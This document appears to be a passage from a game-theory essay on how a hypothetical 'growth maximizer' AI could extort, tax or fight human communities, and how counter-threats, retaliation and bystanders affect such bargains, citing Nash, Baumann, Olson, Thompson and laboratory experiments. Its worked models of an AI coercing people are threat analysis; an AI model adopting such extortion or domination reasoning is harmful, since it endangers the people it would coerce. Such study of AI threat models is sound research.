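Suppose that a growth maximizer and an island community own 100 each, so s is 200. The maximizer can destroy 60 of the islanders' property at a cost to itself of 10, and the islanders cannot retaliate. If the talks fail, the maximizer will have 90 and the islanders 40. The gap is 50, so the islanders give up 25 to avoid the attack, which leaves them with 75 and the maximizer with 125.

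If the islanders can also destroy 60 by using up 10 of their own, a breakdown leaves each side with 30. Because the two sides would be left with the same amount, the split goes back to 100/100.

Now suppose that the islanders can destroy only 30, at a cost of 20. A breakdown could then end in four ways (the maximizer's holdings come first):

| | Islanders hold back | Islanders strike |
|---|---|---|
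| Maximizer holds back | 100 and 100, gap 0 | 70 and 80, gap −10 |
| Maximizer strikes | 90 and 40, gap 50 | 60 and 20, gap 40 |

Whatever the other side does, the maximizer widens the gap by threatening to strike, and the islanders narrow it by making the same threat. The value of the game is therefore 40, and the split is 120/80.

A threat that would do harm h to the other side, at a cost c to the side making it, changes the gap by h − c. It therefore moves the bargain by

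(h − c)/2

The maximizer's threat is worth 25 to it and the islanders' counter-threat is worth 5 to them, so the maximizer gains 20 overall. Subtracting the two values works only if neither attack affects the other side's ability to strike. If the maximizer's attack would also sink half of the islanders' boats, so that they could destroy only 15 at a cost of 10, the maximizer would get 122.5 and the islanders 77.5.

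If carrying out a counter-threat would cause the islanders a loss greater than the harm it did, making it would get them worse terms than making no threat. A threat is worth making only if the ratio of harm to loss is above 1, but that ratio doesn't measure how much the threat is worth. A threat to destroy 2 at a loss of 0.1 has a ratio of 20 and moves the bargain by less than 1, while the islanders' counter-threat has a ratio of only 1.5 and moves it by 5.

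In the valley, the threat to open the dam was worth (30 − 2)/2 = 14, which took the price of the deposit from 8 to minus 6. If the company would lose 5 and the inhabitants 1 when the inhabitants wrecked the turbines, their counter-threat is worth (5 − 1)/2 = 2, and the price rises to minus 4. To cancel the company's threat, the inhabitants would need an attack that made the company lose 28 more than they did. As before, the price depends on how much of the company's capital the inhabitants can reach and how much they would lose by attacking it, not on the company's total wealth.

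### Expensive threats and free ones

The harm a threatened action would do to the player making the threat matters as much as the harm it would do to the other player. Kohlberg and Neyman (2021), in *Cooperative strategic games*, illustrate this with a game in which two players can have 6 between them. If player 1 does what is best for itself, player 2 gets 5 of the 6. But player 1 can also take an action that leaves both with nothing, and the threat of it brings the split to 3 each. If the action would leave player 1 with -1 instead of 0, player 1 gets 2.5 and player 2 gets 3.5. Player 1 never takes the action in either version, but its share still falls by half of the added loss.

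Lloyd Shapley's earlier method for evaluating such games ignored the harm a threat does to the party that carries it out. It started from what each player could guarantee itself whatever the other did, and it gives player 1 a payoff of 3.5 in both versions. Shapley himself saw that his method did not distinguish threats that hurt only the target from threats that hurt both sides. It would have given the maximizer 115 of the 200 and the islanders 85, because it counts the 30 of damage the islanders can do but not the 20 they would lose by doing it. Anyone who judges a weak party's leverage only by the damage it could cause makes the same mistake.

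Some threats cost nothing to carry out. In Kalai and Kalai's example, two hot-dog vendors choose each day between a beach with 200 customers and an airport with 80. One vendor makes $3 per customer and the other makes $1. They earn the most in total, $680, if the $3 vendor has the beach to itself. If the $1 vendor carries out its "threat" to come to the beach too, they split the customers there. The $1 vendor then makes $100 instead of $80, so the threat costs it minus $20, and its rival loses $300. By the rule, its rival should pay it $160 to stay at the airport, and Kalai and Kalai's solution gives the same amount.

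Few people would call this extortion, because the vendor is only threatening to do what it would do anyway. A growth maximizer may often be in the same position. If it wants to dredge the islanders' fishing grounds for minerals, refraining costs it money, and it can ask for payment to refrain without planning to hurt anyone. A counter-threat then has to outweigh the profit from the dredging as well as the harm.

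### Counter-threats against a share maximizer

All these figures assume that the growth maximizer is a stock maximizer. A share maximizer reacts to the same threats quite differently.

If the talks fail and both sides strike, the maximizer has 60 and the islanders have 20. A stock maximizer counts this as a loss of 40, but a share maximizer counts it as a gain, because its share rises from 50% to 75%. The share maximizer would therefore reject any deal that gave it less than 150 of the 200. The islanders would accept any deal that left them more than 20, so they would let the maximizer have anything up to 180. Under Nash's rule, the two sides settle at the midpoint of this range, with 165 for the maximizer and 35 for the islanders.

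The islanders would have done better without the counter-threat. If only the maximizer attacked, it would have 90 of the remaining 130, or 69%. It would then settle for anything above 138, the islanders would concede at most 160, and the split would be about 149 for the maximizer and 51 for the islanders. A counter-strike lowers the maximizer's share only if the ratio of the maximizer's losses to the islanders' losses from that strike is higher than the ratio of what the maximizer and the islanders have left after the maximizer's attack. Here the counter-strike's ratio is only 1.5, while the ratio of what they have left is 90 to 40, or 2.25.

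If the islanders can match the attack, they have equal leverage against a stock maximizer but not against a share maximizer. Suppose they can also destroy 60 at a cost of 10. A breakdown then leaves both sides with 30, which is a disaster for the islanders, but the share maximizer still has 50% of the total, which is all it cares about. Deals that both sides would accept give the share maximizer between 100 and 170, and the split is 135/65 in its favor.

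### Losses without an exchange rate

The rule subtracts one side's loss from the other's, so both must be in the same unit. Kohlberg and Neyman explicitly assume that payoffs are in units of something freely exchangeable, like money. A stock maximizer wants only resources, so it meets this condition, but the islanders may not.

Suppose the maximizer threatens the islanders' burial ground instead of 60 of their property. They would give 1,000 to save it if they had that much, but they own only 100. Under the rule, the threat is worth (1,000 − 10)/2 = 495 to the maximizer. The islanders can't pay that, so they hand over everything. If they can destroy 30 of the maximizer's capital at a cost of 20, the 495 falls to 490. Even if they could destroy all of its remaining capital for free, it would fall only to 450, which is still more than they own, so in both cases they would hand over everything.

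Here the claim that only one side has leverage is close to true, because the islanders' attachment is so large compared with what anybody owns. That reason would be just as strong if the islanders could threaten the maximizer's whole fortune.

The example also assumes that they value their last boat no more than their tenth. People who are running out of food and boats are usually less willing to give them up. Nash's general solution can handle this without a common currency. Because it multiplies the two sides' gains, measuring one side's utility on a different scale doesn't change which deal it picks. It only requires that each side can weigh its own losses against each other. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) recounts that, for the two-player game, Nash proved that a disagreement point based on threats exists and is unique.

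Suppose the islanders value every doubling of their wealth equally, and losing the burial ground would be as bad for them as losing 99% of their property. Under Nash's general solution, they keep about 26 of their 100 without the counter-threat and about 30 with it. The counter-threat now makes a difference, though they are still badly off.

The burial ground is also hard to value in money. What people would pay to keep something can be far less than what they would accept to give it up, and for a grave or a home town they may accept no sum at all. The bargain depends on the lower figure, because the islanders are paying to prevent a loss. If the maximizer carries out the threat, the higher figure better measures what the islanders have lost. They might also refuse on principle to pay ransom for a grave, in which case the threat would gain the maximizer nothing, even if the islanders would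 grieve deeply over the loss.

### Destroying what is being divided

In Nash's model, nobody destroys anything until the talks have failed for good. Dasgupta and Maskin (2007), in *Bargaining and Destructive Power*, object that people often do damage while they are still bargaining. A hostage-taker kills one hostage when a deadline passes and goes on negotiating over the others. In a wage dispute, each side can do damage that mainly hurts the other. The union can neglect the machines, which rules out the deals management would like best, and management can switch to a technology that needs long working hours, which rules out the deals the union would like best.

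The model represents every possible deal as a point on a graph, with one side's gain on the horizontal axis and the other's on the vertical. Together, these points fill a region. The sides take turns, and at each turn a bargainer may delete a small piece of the region, up to a fixed area, and then propose one of the remaining deals. A bargainer always does best by deleting the deals the other side likes most. If the talks went on long enough, the two sides would shrink the region from opposite corners until nothing was left to bargain over.

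Both sides can foresee where this would end, so they agree on that deal at once and destroy nothing. Dasgupta and Maskin prove that this deal lies where a straight line from the origin meets the outer edge of the region, and that the line divides the region into two parts whose areas are in the same ratio as the two sides' destructive powers.

With a fixed sum of money this becomes very simple. Suppose that the sides are dividing 100, and the maximizer gets x. The line cuts the region into two triangles with areas of 50x and 50(100 − x). If the maximizer can delete an area a at each turn and the other side can delete b, then x/(100 − x) = a/b, so the maximizer's share is

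a/(a + b)

The split depends only on the ratio of the two sides' destructive power. A side with twice the other's power gets two-thirds, whether the powers are 2 and 1 or 60 and 30, because the sides could keep deleting for as long as necessary. A side with no power gets practically nothing, whereas the islanders in Nash's model kept 75 even when they could not retaliate.

A counter-threat should worry a growth maximizer that is hard to reach. The inhabitants of the valley may be unable to reach the company's turbines, but they can ruin the lithium it hopes to buy, for instance by flooding the richest part of the deposit. In Dasgupta and Maskin's model, their ability to do this counts in full, whatever the company owns elsewhere. The model's solution also stays the same if we rescale either side's utility, so we don't need to convert the inhabitants' losses into dollars.

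But Dasgupta and Maskin's model doesn't fit the threat to the old town, because it assumes that the destruction never changes what each side has if they make no deal. They say Nash assumed the opposite. The inhabitants had their town before the company arrived, and they would lose it without a deal. A real dispute would probably involve damage both to the prize and to what each side already has.

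Being the only player with destructive power may not determine the outcome of a bargain. In *Strategic bargaining with destructive power*, Manzini (1999) studied alternating offers when only one player can permanently damage the pie being divided. In one equilibrium that player uses the power, but the ordinary outcome of Rubinstein's model, in which the terms depend on the players' patience, is also an equilibrium.

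The immediate agreement in Dasgupta and Maskin's model also depends on each side knowing exactly what the other can destroy. If the sides were unsure, some destruction would normally take place. Dasgupta and Maskin suggest that strikes may be partly a way for bargainers to find this out.

### Fighting when both sides know everything

Slantchev (2003), in *The Power to Hurt*, shows that two fully informed parties can still fight, even though they could avoid the losses by agreeing on the eventual settlement beforehand.

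In this model, two states divide a flow of benefits and take turns making offers. After each refusal, they play a round in which either may attack. An attack benefits no one, and both states do best in each round if neither attacks. Each side knows everything about the other. They can settle immediately without fighting, but in some equilibria they fight for several rounds and then agree on terms they could have had at the start.

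Each side keeps fighting until the agreed round because stopping early would leave it with a settlement worse than the fighting. Many different settlements can be stable once both sides expect them, including some that are quite bad for one side. The threat of a bad settlement therefore works if both sides understand that whichever stops early will have to accept the stable settlement that is worst for it.

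How bad the settlement can be depends on how much each side can hurt the other. Suppose the maximizer and the islanders each have an income of 100 a year. The maximizer can deprive the islanders of 60 a year, and they can deprive it of 30. If both are equally and extremely patient, Slantchev's formulas allow any settlement that gives the maximizer between 85 and 130. The bottom of the range is 100 minus half the harm the islanders can do, and the top is 100 plus half the harm the maximizer can do. If the islanders could barely hurt the maximizer, the range would run from about 100 to 130.

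In this model, a counter-threat makes better settlements possible for the islanders but doesn't guarantee one. They might still end up with 70, as they might have without it. The range also depends on how patient each side is. If the maximizer discounts the future at 0.30 a year and the islanders at 0.03, the top of the range falls from 130 to about 105, provided the rounds are short.

Slantchev distinguishes between being able to inflict losses and being able to bear them. A state that hurts its enemy also takes on losses or risks of its own, and these depend on more than the enemy's defenses. During the Vietnam War, President Johnson's administration forbade bombing irrigation works in the North. Bombing them might have hurt Hanoi badly, but Johnson feared it would bring China into the war. The islanders may likewise be able to reach a power station but be afraid to hit it, because a neighbor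 they depend on uses the same grid.

Slantchev concludes that wars often end because one side has become less able to hurt the other, not only because someone has won. A growth maximizer that can rebuild its weapons between rounds would stay able to hurt its opponent longer than an opponent that can't rebuild could hurt it.

Slantchev builds on the negotiation model of Busch and Wen, who also found that some negotiations of this kind have only one equilibrium, with immediate agreement. Even when many settlements are possible, there are arguments for expecting a particular one. Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, offer such an argument for repeated games in which the players can sign contracts. It supports Nash's division, which would be 120/80 in the islanders' case. They also find that explaining why anyone would carry out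 a threat is much less of a problem in these games.

### How far people move in the laboratory

In Nash's formula, raising one side's disagreement payoff by 1 should raise its final payoff by 0.5 and lower the other side's by 0.5. Anbarci and Feltovich (2013), in *How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?*, tested this on people. Pairs of subjects divided a sum of money, and both knew what each would get if they failed to agree, which varied at random from round to round. The subjects responded only about half as much as the theory predicts. Anbarci and Feltovich show that risk aversion can't explain this weak response, but a simple model in which people care about each other's payoffs can.

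The experiments used two kinds of bargaining. In one, each subject made a single demand, and both got what they asked for if the demands were compatible. In the other, they could exchange offers freely until time ran out. A follow-up, *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?* (Anbarci and Feltovich, 2017), reports that changing either side's disagreement payoff by 1 moved the outcome by about 0.2 with single demands and 0.3 with free bargaining. A subject's own disagreement payoff and the opponent's had effects of about the same size, which supports giving harm and cost equal weight. If we use 0.3 instead of 0.5, the maximizer's threat is worth 15 instead of 25, and the islanders' counter-threat is worth 3 instead of 5. The split with both threats is then 112/88.

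The follow-up suggests that the appeal of an equal split explains much of the weak response. The subjects, mostly students at the University of Aberdeen, earned their disagreement payoffs by turning strings of letters into numbers, at 15 pence a string, and then bargained over £10. Some got much shorter strings than others. In about a quarter of the pairs, one subject earned more than £5, so an equal split would have left that subject worse off than no deal.

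| | Response as a share of the prediction | Agreements that were equal splits |
|---|---|---|
| Single demands, nobody above £5 | 25% | 54% |
| Free bargaining, nobody above £5 | 68% | 42% |
| Single demands, one subject above £5 | 72% | 5% |
| Free bargaining, one subject above £5 | 87% | 8% |

(Both columns count only pairs that agreed.)

The last response is close enough to 100% that the theory could be right for that case. People seem to choose an equal split when both can accept it, and to use their bargaining position more fully when one of them can't. Even then, some people don't use it fully. In a 1982 experiment by Hoffman and Spitzer, which Anbarci and Feltovich discuss, a substantial number of pairs bargaining face to face split the money equally, although one of them could have had more by walking away.

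A stock maximizer facing the islanders could accept an equal split, since a breakdown would leave it with 90 at most, but a share maximizer couldn't, because it would have well over half of what remained after a breakdown. So if people bargained with growth maximizers as they do with each other, counter-threats against a stock maximizer might matter less than Nash's formula implies, and the islanders might get close to 100 anyway.

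But an indifferent growth maximizer would ask for everything its position allowed. The subjects' losses also depended on luck or typing, and nobody had threatened to cause them. People who are angry about a threat may concede less than these subjects did, or be more willing to let the talks fail. In the follow-up, 38% of the pairs that made single demands failed to agree, as did 20% of those that could bargain freely. The people in those failed pairs lost a few pounds each. If the maximizer and the islanders fail to agree and both carry out their threats, they will lose 120 of the 200 they started with.

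## What it costs each side to carry out a threat

If the maximizer and the islanders both strike, the 120 they lose covers only what the attacks destroy or use up. Fighting can also end trade between them, provoke further attacks and let a third party get ahead of both. An agent that makes threats has to allow for these losses too, because some of its targets will refuse its demands.

### Baumann's three ratios

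Tobias Baumann offers a quick way to judge whether extortion is likely to pay in *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats*. Alice and Bob each own $10,000. Alice has a button that would destroy all of Bob's money at a cost to her of $500, and she threatens to press it unless he sends her $1,000. Baumann calculates three ratios:

- Gain to loss: Alice gains $1,000 if Bob pays and loses $500 if he refuses and she presses the button, which gives 2.
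- Yielding to refusing: paying costs Bob $1,000, and refusing would leave him another $9,000 worse off if Alice pressed the button, which gives 0.11.
- Harm to cost: Bob would lose $10,000 and Alice $500, which gives 20.

As a rule of thumb, Baumann expects extortion to work well only if the ratio of gain to loss is above 1, the ratio of yielding to refusing is below 1, and the ratio of harm to cost is above 1. If Alice demanded $9,000, for example, the ratio of yielding to refusing would be 9, and Bob would have little reason to pay.

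Two of these cut-offs are easier to understand as probabilities. If Alice is risk-neutral and would certainly press the button after a refusal, her threat is worth making when she thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that Bob will pay. Bob should pay if he thinks there is more than a 10% chance that she will press it. For both of them, a ratio of 1 corresponds to a 50% chance, so Baumann's cut-offs suit people who have no idea what the other side will do.

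Now suppose Bob has a button too. It would destroy $5,000 of Alice's money at no cost to him, and he is certain to press it if she presses hers.

| | Only Alice has a button | Bob can strike back |
|---|---|---|
| Gain to loss | 2 | 0.18 |
| Yielding to refusing | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Harm to cost | 20 | 1.8 |
| Chance of payment that Alice needs | 33% | 85% |

Bob has as much to fear from refusing as before, but Alice now risks $5,500 to win $1,000. Baumann's real-world example is the Cold War. Each superpower could have devastated the other, but neither could sensibly have demanded money by threatening a nuclear attack, because it had too much to lose.

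Under Nash's rule, which values a threat at half the difference between the harm and the cost, Alice could still get $2,250 out of Bob. But the rule assumes that bargainers always reach a deal, so it leaves out the attacks Alice has to pay for whenever she misjudges Bob.

### Whether a ruined target can retaliate

Retaliation usually costs something, and Alice's button would leave Bob with nothing. In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Baumann gives Bob a button that destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his own. Baumann adds the losses from both buttons, so an attack costs Alice $2,500 and Bob $11,000, and the ratio of harm to cost falls from 20 to 4.4. But Bob owns only $10,000. If he has to pay the last $1,000 after Alice has pressed her button, he can't retaliate, and Alice can ignore his button.

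Bob can solve this by paying in advance. He might build a weapon that works without further spending, or leave money with an ally whom Alice can't reach. Nuclear powers keep missile submarines at sea for much the same reason. The people of the valley are better placed than Bob, because they could still reach the turbines after the flood destroyed their town.

Bob also has to be willing to retaliate when he no longer gains from it. A growth maximizer in his position would put whatever it had left into growing again, unless a reputation for revenge would help it grow more. People often retaliate even when they gain nothing, and *Credible Threats* (2025) models one reason. If someone warns a rival not to do something and thinks the rival believed him, he is more frustrated when the rival does it anyway. This frustration can make him prefer to punish the rival at a loss to himself rather than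 share, so giving the warning can make it credible.

An indifferent agent doesn't get frustrated, so it would need some other way to make its threats credible, such as a machine it can't switch off. A very intelligent agent could also be at a disadvantage. Baumann mentions an argument that if an AI could predict people perfectly but remained opaque to them, they could commit themselves first and the AI would know they meant it.

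### Counting the costs and gains

In the valley, if the company opens the dam, it loses 2 in water and repairs. It also ends the sale of the deposit, from which each side would have gained 2 without any threats. The company is therefore 4 worse off and the valley 32, so the harm-to-cost ratio is 8 instead of 15. If the inhabitants then wreck the turbines, the losses rise to 9 and 33, and the ratio falls to 3.7.

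The full list is longer:

| | Growth maximizer that carries out its threat | Human-centered party that retaliates |
|---|---|---|
| Direct expense | Weapons, repairs, and whatever the money would have earned | The same, paid from what the attack has left |
| Lost trade | Goods, work and payments from the target | Goods and payments from the maximizer |
| Retaliation | Destroyed capital and the time needed to replace it | Another attack on people or places |
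| Bystanders | A smaller share of all resources, and territory that others claim first | Little, unless a bystander is dangerous too |
| A weaker opponent | Less competition and less need for arms | Less danger from the next threat |
| Reputation | Later targets may pay sooner, or may join forces against it | Later extortionists may choose someone else |

The entries on retaliation are the most unequal. The company risks more of its capital, while the inhabitants might provoke a second flood that submerges the cemetery, and no gain elsewhere on the list would make up for that loss.

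A reputation for carrying out threats can be worth a lot to an agent that will face many targets. Pressing the button costs Alice $500, so she comes out ahead if it persuades one later target to hand over $1,000 he would otherwise have kept. If Bob strikes back and her cost rises to $5,500, she needs six such targets. A growth maximizer that faces only one opponent doesn't get this benefit. Baumann observes that a mafia can gain authority by carrying out threats, but that other people may become less willing to cooperate with a known extortionist. He expects the effect on reputation to be bad for the threatener in most cases, though he thinks this is far from clear.

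Reputation also matters to Bob, because giving in shows other extortionists that he pays. If his payment of $1,000 led to four more demands of the same size, giving in would cost him $5,000 in total, and he should refuse unless he thought Alice at least 50% likely to press the button.

### Bystanders

Two parties that fight each other both lose ground to everyone who stays out. Suppose that an attacker owns W out of a world total of T, and that its attack costs it c and does harm h to the target. Its share goes from W/T to (W − c)/(T − c − h). This is an increase only if

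h/c > (T − W)/W

The harm-to-cost ratio therefore has to exceed the ratio of everyone else's holdings to the attacker's own. The maximizer that can destroy 60 of the islanders' property at a cost of 10 has a harm-to-cost ratio of 6, so attacking increases its share if it owns more than a seventh of the world. If the islanders strike back, destroying 30 at a cost of 20, the maximizer loses 40 in total and the islanders lose 80. The ratio falls to 2, and the maximizer gains share only if it owns more than a third.

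A share maximizer that would fight the islanders if the two of them were alone should therefore avoid the fight in a world of ten equal powers. Even if the islanders don't resist, its share falls from 10% to 9.7%. The bystanders' wealth matters to a stock maximizer only if it leaves less for the maximizer itself, for example if they buy the lithium while it is repairing the dam, or reach a galaxy that it was planning to settle.

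Baumann suggests that potential victims promise to defend each other, so that an extortionist who threatens one of them has to face them all. But each member would rather leave the fighting to the others, and an agent that expects to make threats but never receive them has no reason to join.

Suppose Bob's $10,000 belonged to ten people with $1,000 each. If the others did nothing when Alice threatened one of them, she could extort them one at a time. If all ten retaliated, she would risk as much as before for a tenth of the money. She could instead threaten all ten at once, but each would be tempted to refuse and hope the others paid. Baumann thinks splitting up like this might discourage extortion, but he isn't confident, and says joining together might work better.

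### The stationary bandit

Carrying out a threat is especially damaging to an agent that lives off its target. The economist Mancur Olson made this argument about bandits and kings in 1993. A roving bandit takes everything he finds, since he has no stake in what the victims produce next year. A stationary bandit, who controls a district and keeps other thieves out, does better to take part of each harvest and leave people enough to make farming worthwhile. If he takes 40% of what they grow, he loses 40 cents whenever a dollar's worth of crops burns. Olson called this stake in the victims' output an encompassing interest.

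Thompson applied the idea in November 2025 to a version of the zinc-seeking superintelligence that no government can punish and that people can't escape. If it seizes all the zinc that people have mined, it gets S at once, but they then have less reason to mine and it gets only s in each later period. If it taxes them, it gets T every period. Thompson assumes that S is greater than T, and T greater than s. If the superintelligence values each period's zinc at δ times that of the period before, taxing is at least as good as seizing when

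T/(1 − δ) ≥ S + δs/(1 − δ)

which simplifies to

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

With S = 100, T = 40 and s = 10, for example, it will tax if δ is at least 0.67.

Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient enough to tax rather than take everything now, because it has no natural lifespan and most of its existence lies in the future. But a long lifespan doesn't guarantee that a growth maximizer is patient, since a growth rate of g acts like a discount rate of g. At g = 0.30, zinc that arrives a year late is worth 74% as much as zinc now, so with these numbers the maximizer taxes. At g = 3, it is worth only 5% as much, so the maximizer takes everything now. The maximizer switches from taxing to taking everything at a growth rate of about 0.41. Above that rate, it would tax only if the output it was taxing also grew fast.

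The same is true of the income an agent gives up by carrying out a threat. Suppose the valley pays the mining company 3 a year, and opening the dam would end the payments. This income is worth 10 today to a company growing at 0.30, so that company's cost of opening the dam rises from 2 to 12. The income is worth only 1 to a company growing at 3.

People are better off if they can leave. In another version of Thompson's model, there are several superintelligences, and people who lose everything to one can move part of their mining to a rival that takes less. The condition for restraint has the same form as before, but a moderate level of theft replaces the tax. Because the rival gains taxpayers without fighting, the local superintelligence has another reason to fear bystanders.

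An encompassing interest protects output. Thompson argues that even a superintelligence that enslaved people would give them health care and education if this made them produce more. But the lithium would be just as valuable to the company if the old town were under water, and the miners would probably go on working. A stationary bandit can therefore threaten a town or a burial ground without risking much of its income, though grief and anger might reduce output.

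### Targets that produce nothing useful

Thompson's result depends on T being greater than s. Suppose the maximizer could clear the people out and put its own robots on their land, and the robots would bring it 50 a year while the tax brings only 40. It would then do better by seizing everything, both immediately and in every later year, so no amount of patience would make it hold back.

Thompson replies with the principle of comparative advantage. Even if a superintelligence is better than people at mining zinc, its computing power may be worth more in other work, such as interstellar engineering, so it should leave the mining to them. This shows that it could gain by giving people work, but not that their work would be worth more than the land and power they use. A growth maximizer that keeps building mining robots and computers will also gain less and less from leaving the mining to people.

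Thompson also considers a self-sufficient AI that doesn't want anything people own. It has little reason to steal, but its projects might do people great harm, for example through pollution. He suggests people could pay it to cause less harm, and would be willing to pay more the worse the harm is. But an agent that wants nothing people have won't accept payment. A growth maximizer would accept, since it always wants more resources. But if it is too strong to punish, it could take whatever people offered, unless they were offering future production.

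A maximizer that needs nothing from its targets loses no trade or income when it carries out a threat. It can lose only the resources it uses to carry out the threat and whatever retaliation or bystanders' reactions take from it.

### When victory compounds

Thompson's superintelligence spares people because it is patient, but *Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information* (Garfinkel and Skaperdas 2000) shows that patience can also favor war. Two sides who understand their situation perfectly may still prefer to fight, although settling would be better in the short run. A settlement divides what is available today, while a war may give the winner a permanent advantage, which compounds if doing better than an opponent today means doing better tomorrow. The more an agent cares about the future, the more this advantage is worth to it.

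McBride and Skaperdas (2014), in *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*, set out a simple version. Two sides compete for a prize in every period, and each spends e on arms. If they settle, they share the prize, but they have to go on paying for arms because neither trusts the other to disarm. If they fight, they destroy an amount D once. The loser is then out of the contest for good, and the winner takes the whole prize in every later period without needing any arms. If p is the chance that another period follows, they can expect p/(1 − p) later periods. When they are equally strong, fighting is better for both, on average, if the arms they would save are worth more than the destruction:

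2e × p/(1 − p) > D

McBride and Skaperdas tested this on 72 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. Pairs of students competed for a prize of 100 points, and each student spent 30 on arms. If both chose to split the prize, each got 20 points per round. If either chose conflict, 30 points were destroyed and the computer picked a winner at random. The winner got 40 points in that round and 100 in each later one, while the loser lost 30 in that round and got nothing after that. Conflict therefore earned more points on average if p, the chance of another round, was above one third.

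| Chance of another round | Average points from splitting | Average points from conflict | Choices of conflict | Pairs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 5 | 27% | 51% |
| 50% | 40 | 55 | 63% | 13% |
| 75% | 80 | 155 | 66% | 8% |

The students fought much more when they expected the game to continue, as the theory predicts. But they still chose conflict more than a quarter of the time when there was only one round, even though fighting lost them 15 points on average. Raising the chance of another round from 50% to 75% made no significant difference overall.

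Victory is unusually valuable in this design because the loser can never come back and there are no third parties. If the winner had to keep spending 30 per round on arms to guard against a third party, conflict would be worthwhile only if p was above 50%. If it had to spend 60, conflict would never be worthwhile. A victory over the islanders is therefore worth much less if the maximizer then has to arm against their neighbors.

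Patience therefore makes an agent gentler toward people who supply it and more aggressive toward rivals. If we treat a round as a year and p as a discount factor, a maximizer with a growth rate of 0.30 would tax Thompson's miners but fight McBride and Skaperdas's rival. A maximizer with a growth rate of 3 would rob the miners and settle with the rival, because it could gain more by investing its money this year than by spending it on a war that pays off later. If the prize also grew quickly, the faster-growing maximizer would want to fight too.

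Two other theoretical papers give further reasons why a side might not want to settle. Chang and Luo, in *Endogenous Destruction in Conflict*, find that equally strong sides spend more on arms to guard a settlement than they would to fight, so they fight if a war would destroy less than they would save on arms. Schaller and Skaperdas (2019), in *Bargaining and Conflict with Up-front Investments*, find that a much stronger side may prefer conflict because its chance of winning everything is greater than the share it would get by bargaining. When the sides are closer in strength, both prefer to bargain. A counter-threat that looks too weak to win a war could therefore still help to prevent one if it narrows the gap in strength enough.

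More destructive weapons can also make war less attractive. *The Costs of Conflict*, an experiment that builds on McBride and Skaperdas's work, compares conflicts that destroy a fixed amount with conflicts that destroy more when the players are more heavily armed. It predicts that cooperation is more likely when destruction increases with arms. If an arms race in the valley gave both sides the means to ruin the deposit, a war would leave little for the winner.

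### The trucking game

In these models, nobody fights unless they expect to gain from it on average. The textbook chapter *Resource Dilemma Games* (2016) describes a 1960 experiment in which the psychologists Morton Deutsch and Robert Krauss studied how people use a threat when they are trying to make money. In each pair of women, one ran an imaginary trucking company called Acme and the other ran Bolt. Each player started with $4 and earned 60 cents per delivery, minus 1 cent for every second the trip took. The short road had a one-lane stretch, so if the trucks met there, one had to back up. A longer road was always open, but anyone who took it lost at least 10 cents on the trip.

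In some pairs, only Acme had a gate, which it could close to keep Bolt off the short road. In others, both players had gates, and in the rest neither did. Closing a gate delayed the other player but destroyed nothing, so it was the kind of action people might threaten to take against a growth maximizer.

Over 20 trips, pairs without gates made about $2 between them, pairs in which only Acme had a gate lost about $4, and pairs with two gates lost nearly $9. When only Acme had a gate, it did better than Bolt but worse than players in pairs with no gates. Bolt did even worse when both had gates. In *The Face of Bargaining*, Deutsch likewise reports that players found it hardest to agree when both could make threats, and that they maximized their payoffs only when neither could.

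This suggests that counter-threats work poorly, at least among people who have just met. Bolt could use its gate to respond to Acme, but the two then blocked each other on the road while their costs rose. In principle, Bolt could have kept its gate open and used it only as a deterrent.

Ramsey's *Social Psychological Threat Research* (1974) reviews early follow-ups that varied the game and produced more complicated results. Letting the players talk did not undo the damage, but players did better if the experimenters had taught them to make fair proposals, or if they talked after reaching a deadlock instead of before. Hornstein found in 1965 that bargaining was more profitable when the threats were small and the players had unequal power to threaten. Brown found in 1968 that people were more likely to retaliate after losing face in front of an audience that mattered to them. According to the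 textbook chapter, many players also learned to cope with the gates and earned more as the game went on.

Deutsch himself wrote in 1973 that threats do not inevitably have such bad effects. Players in the early experiments probably saw the threats as illegitimate. People may accept a threat from someone whose status or need seems to justify it, and Kelley's 1965 research also emphasized legitimacy. The experiments are also weaker evidence because at least some of the losses must have been imaginary. The average pair with two gates lost more than the $8 it started with, and people may be more willing to waste imaginary money.

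A more recent experiment, *Bargaining Under the Threat of a Nuclear Option* (Heinicke, Mill and Orzen, 2024), used real negotiations and a much more destructive threat. Pairs exchanged offers to divide 100 tokens. If they failed to agree, each player normally got a payoff announced in advance. In some pairs, one player could then trigger a "nuclear option" that did devastating damage to the other and serious damage to himself. The pair would not meet again, so a player who cared only about his own earnings would never have used it.

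Some players used the option anyway. It lowered the pairs' joint earnings and left the threatened players considerably worse off, while the players who held it gained only against opponents who bargained especially hard. The option also made agreement more common, but mainly when the two players would have earned more in total by not agreeing. Heinicke and colleagues explain the results with a model of spite and impulsiveness.

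A growth maximizer has neither, and it wouldn't keep a truck on the road to save face. It would open its gate as soon as the delay cost it more than it expected to win, now or in later disputes. That makes it less likely than Acme to waste money on a standoff, but the other side may still do so. Kamei and Tabero (2025), in *Motivations behind Peer-to-Peer (Counter-)Punishment in Public Goods Games*, tested whether groups handle retaliation better than individuals. Their subjects could punish each other and retaliate when punished, and some decided in teams of three after discussion. The ability to punish had only modest effects whether individuals or teams decided, so the valley's inhabitants may not use reprisals much better by voting on them than one angry inhabitant would alone.

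## Attempts to deter by threatening an opponent's power and growth

Governments have tried to deter each other by threatening an opponent's power and growth, and two recent confrontations involved the chips and data centers that a growth-maximizing AI would need. Nobody has yet had to deter a pure growth maximizer, and these cases are only partial tests because governments also care about people, territory and their own survival.

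### The countervailing strategy

In the 1960s, the United States threatened Soviet society as a whole. One version of Defense Secretary Robert McNamara's "assured destruction" standard required American forces to be able to answer a nuclear attack by killing at least a fifth of the Soviet population and destroying half of Soviet industry. By the 1970s, some American strategists doubted that this was the right threat, reasoning that leaders who had risen under Stalin might care less about their citizens than about staying in power.

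President Jimmy Carter signed Presidential Directive 59 in July 1980, and his defense secretary, Harold Brown, presented the policy to the public as the "countervailing strategy". The United States would target what it thought Soviet leaders valued: their political and military control, their nuclear and conventional forces, and the industry that could sustain a war. Brown wanted those leaders to see that they could not come out ahead in any nuclear war, small or large.

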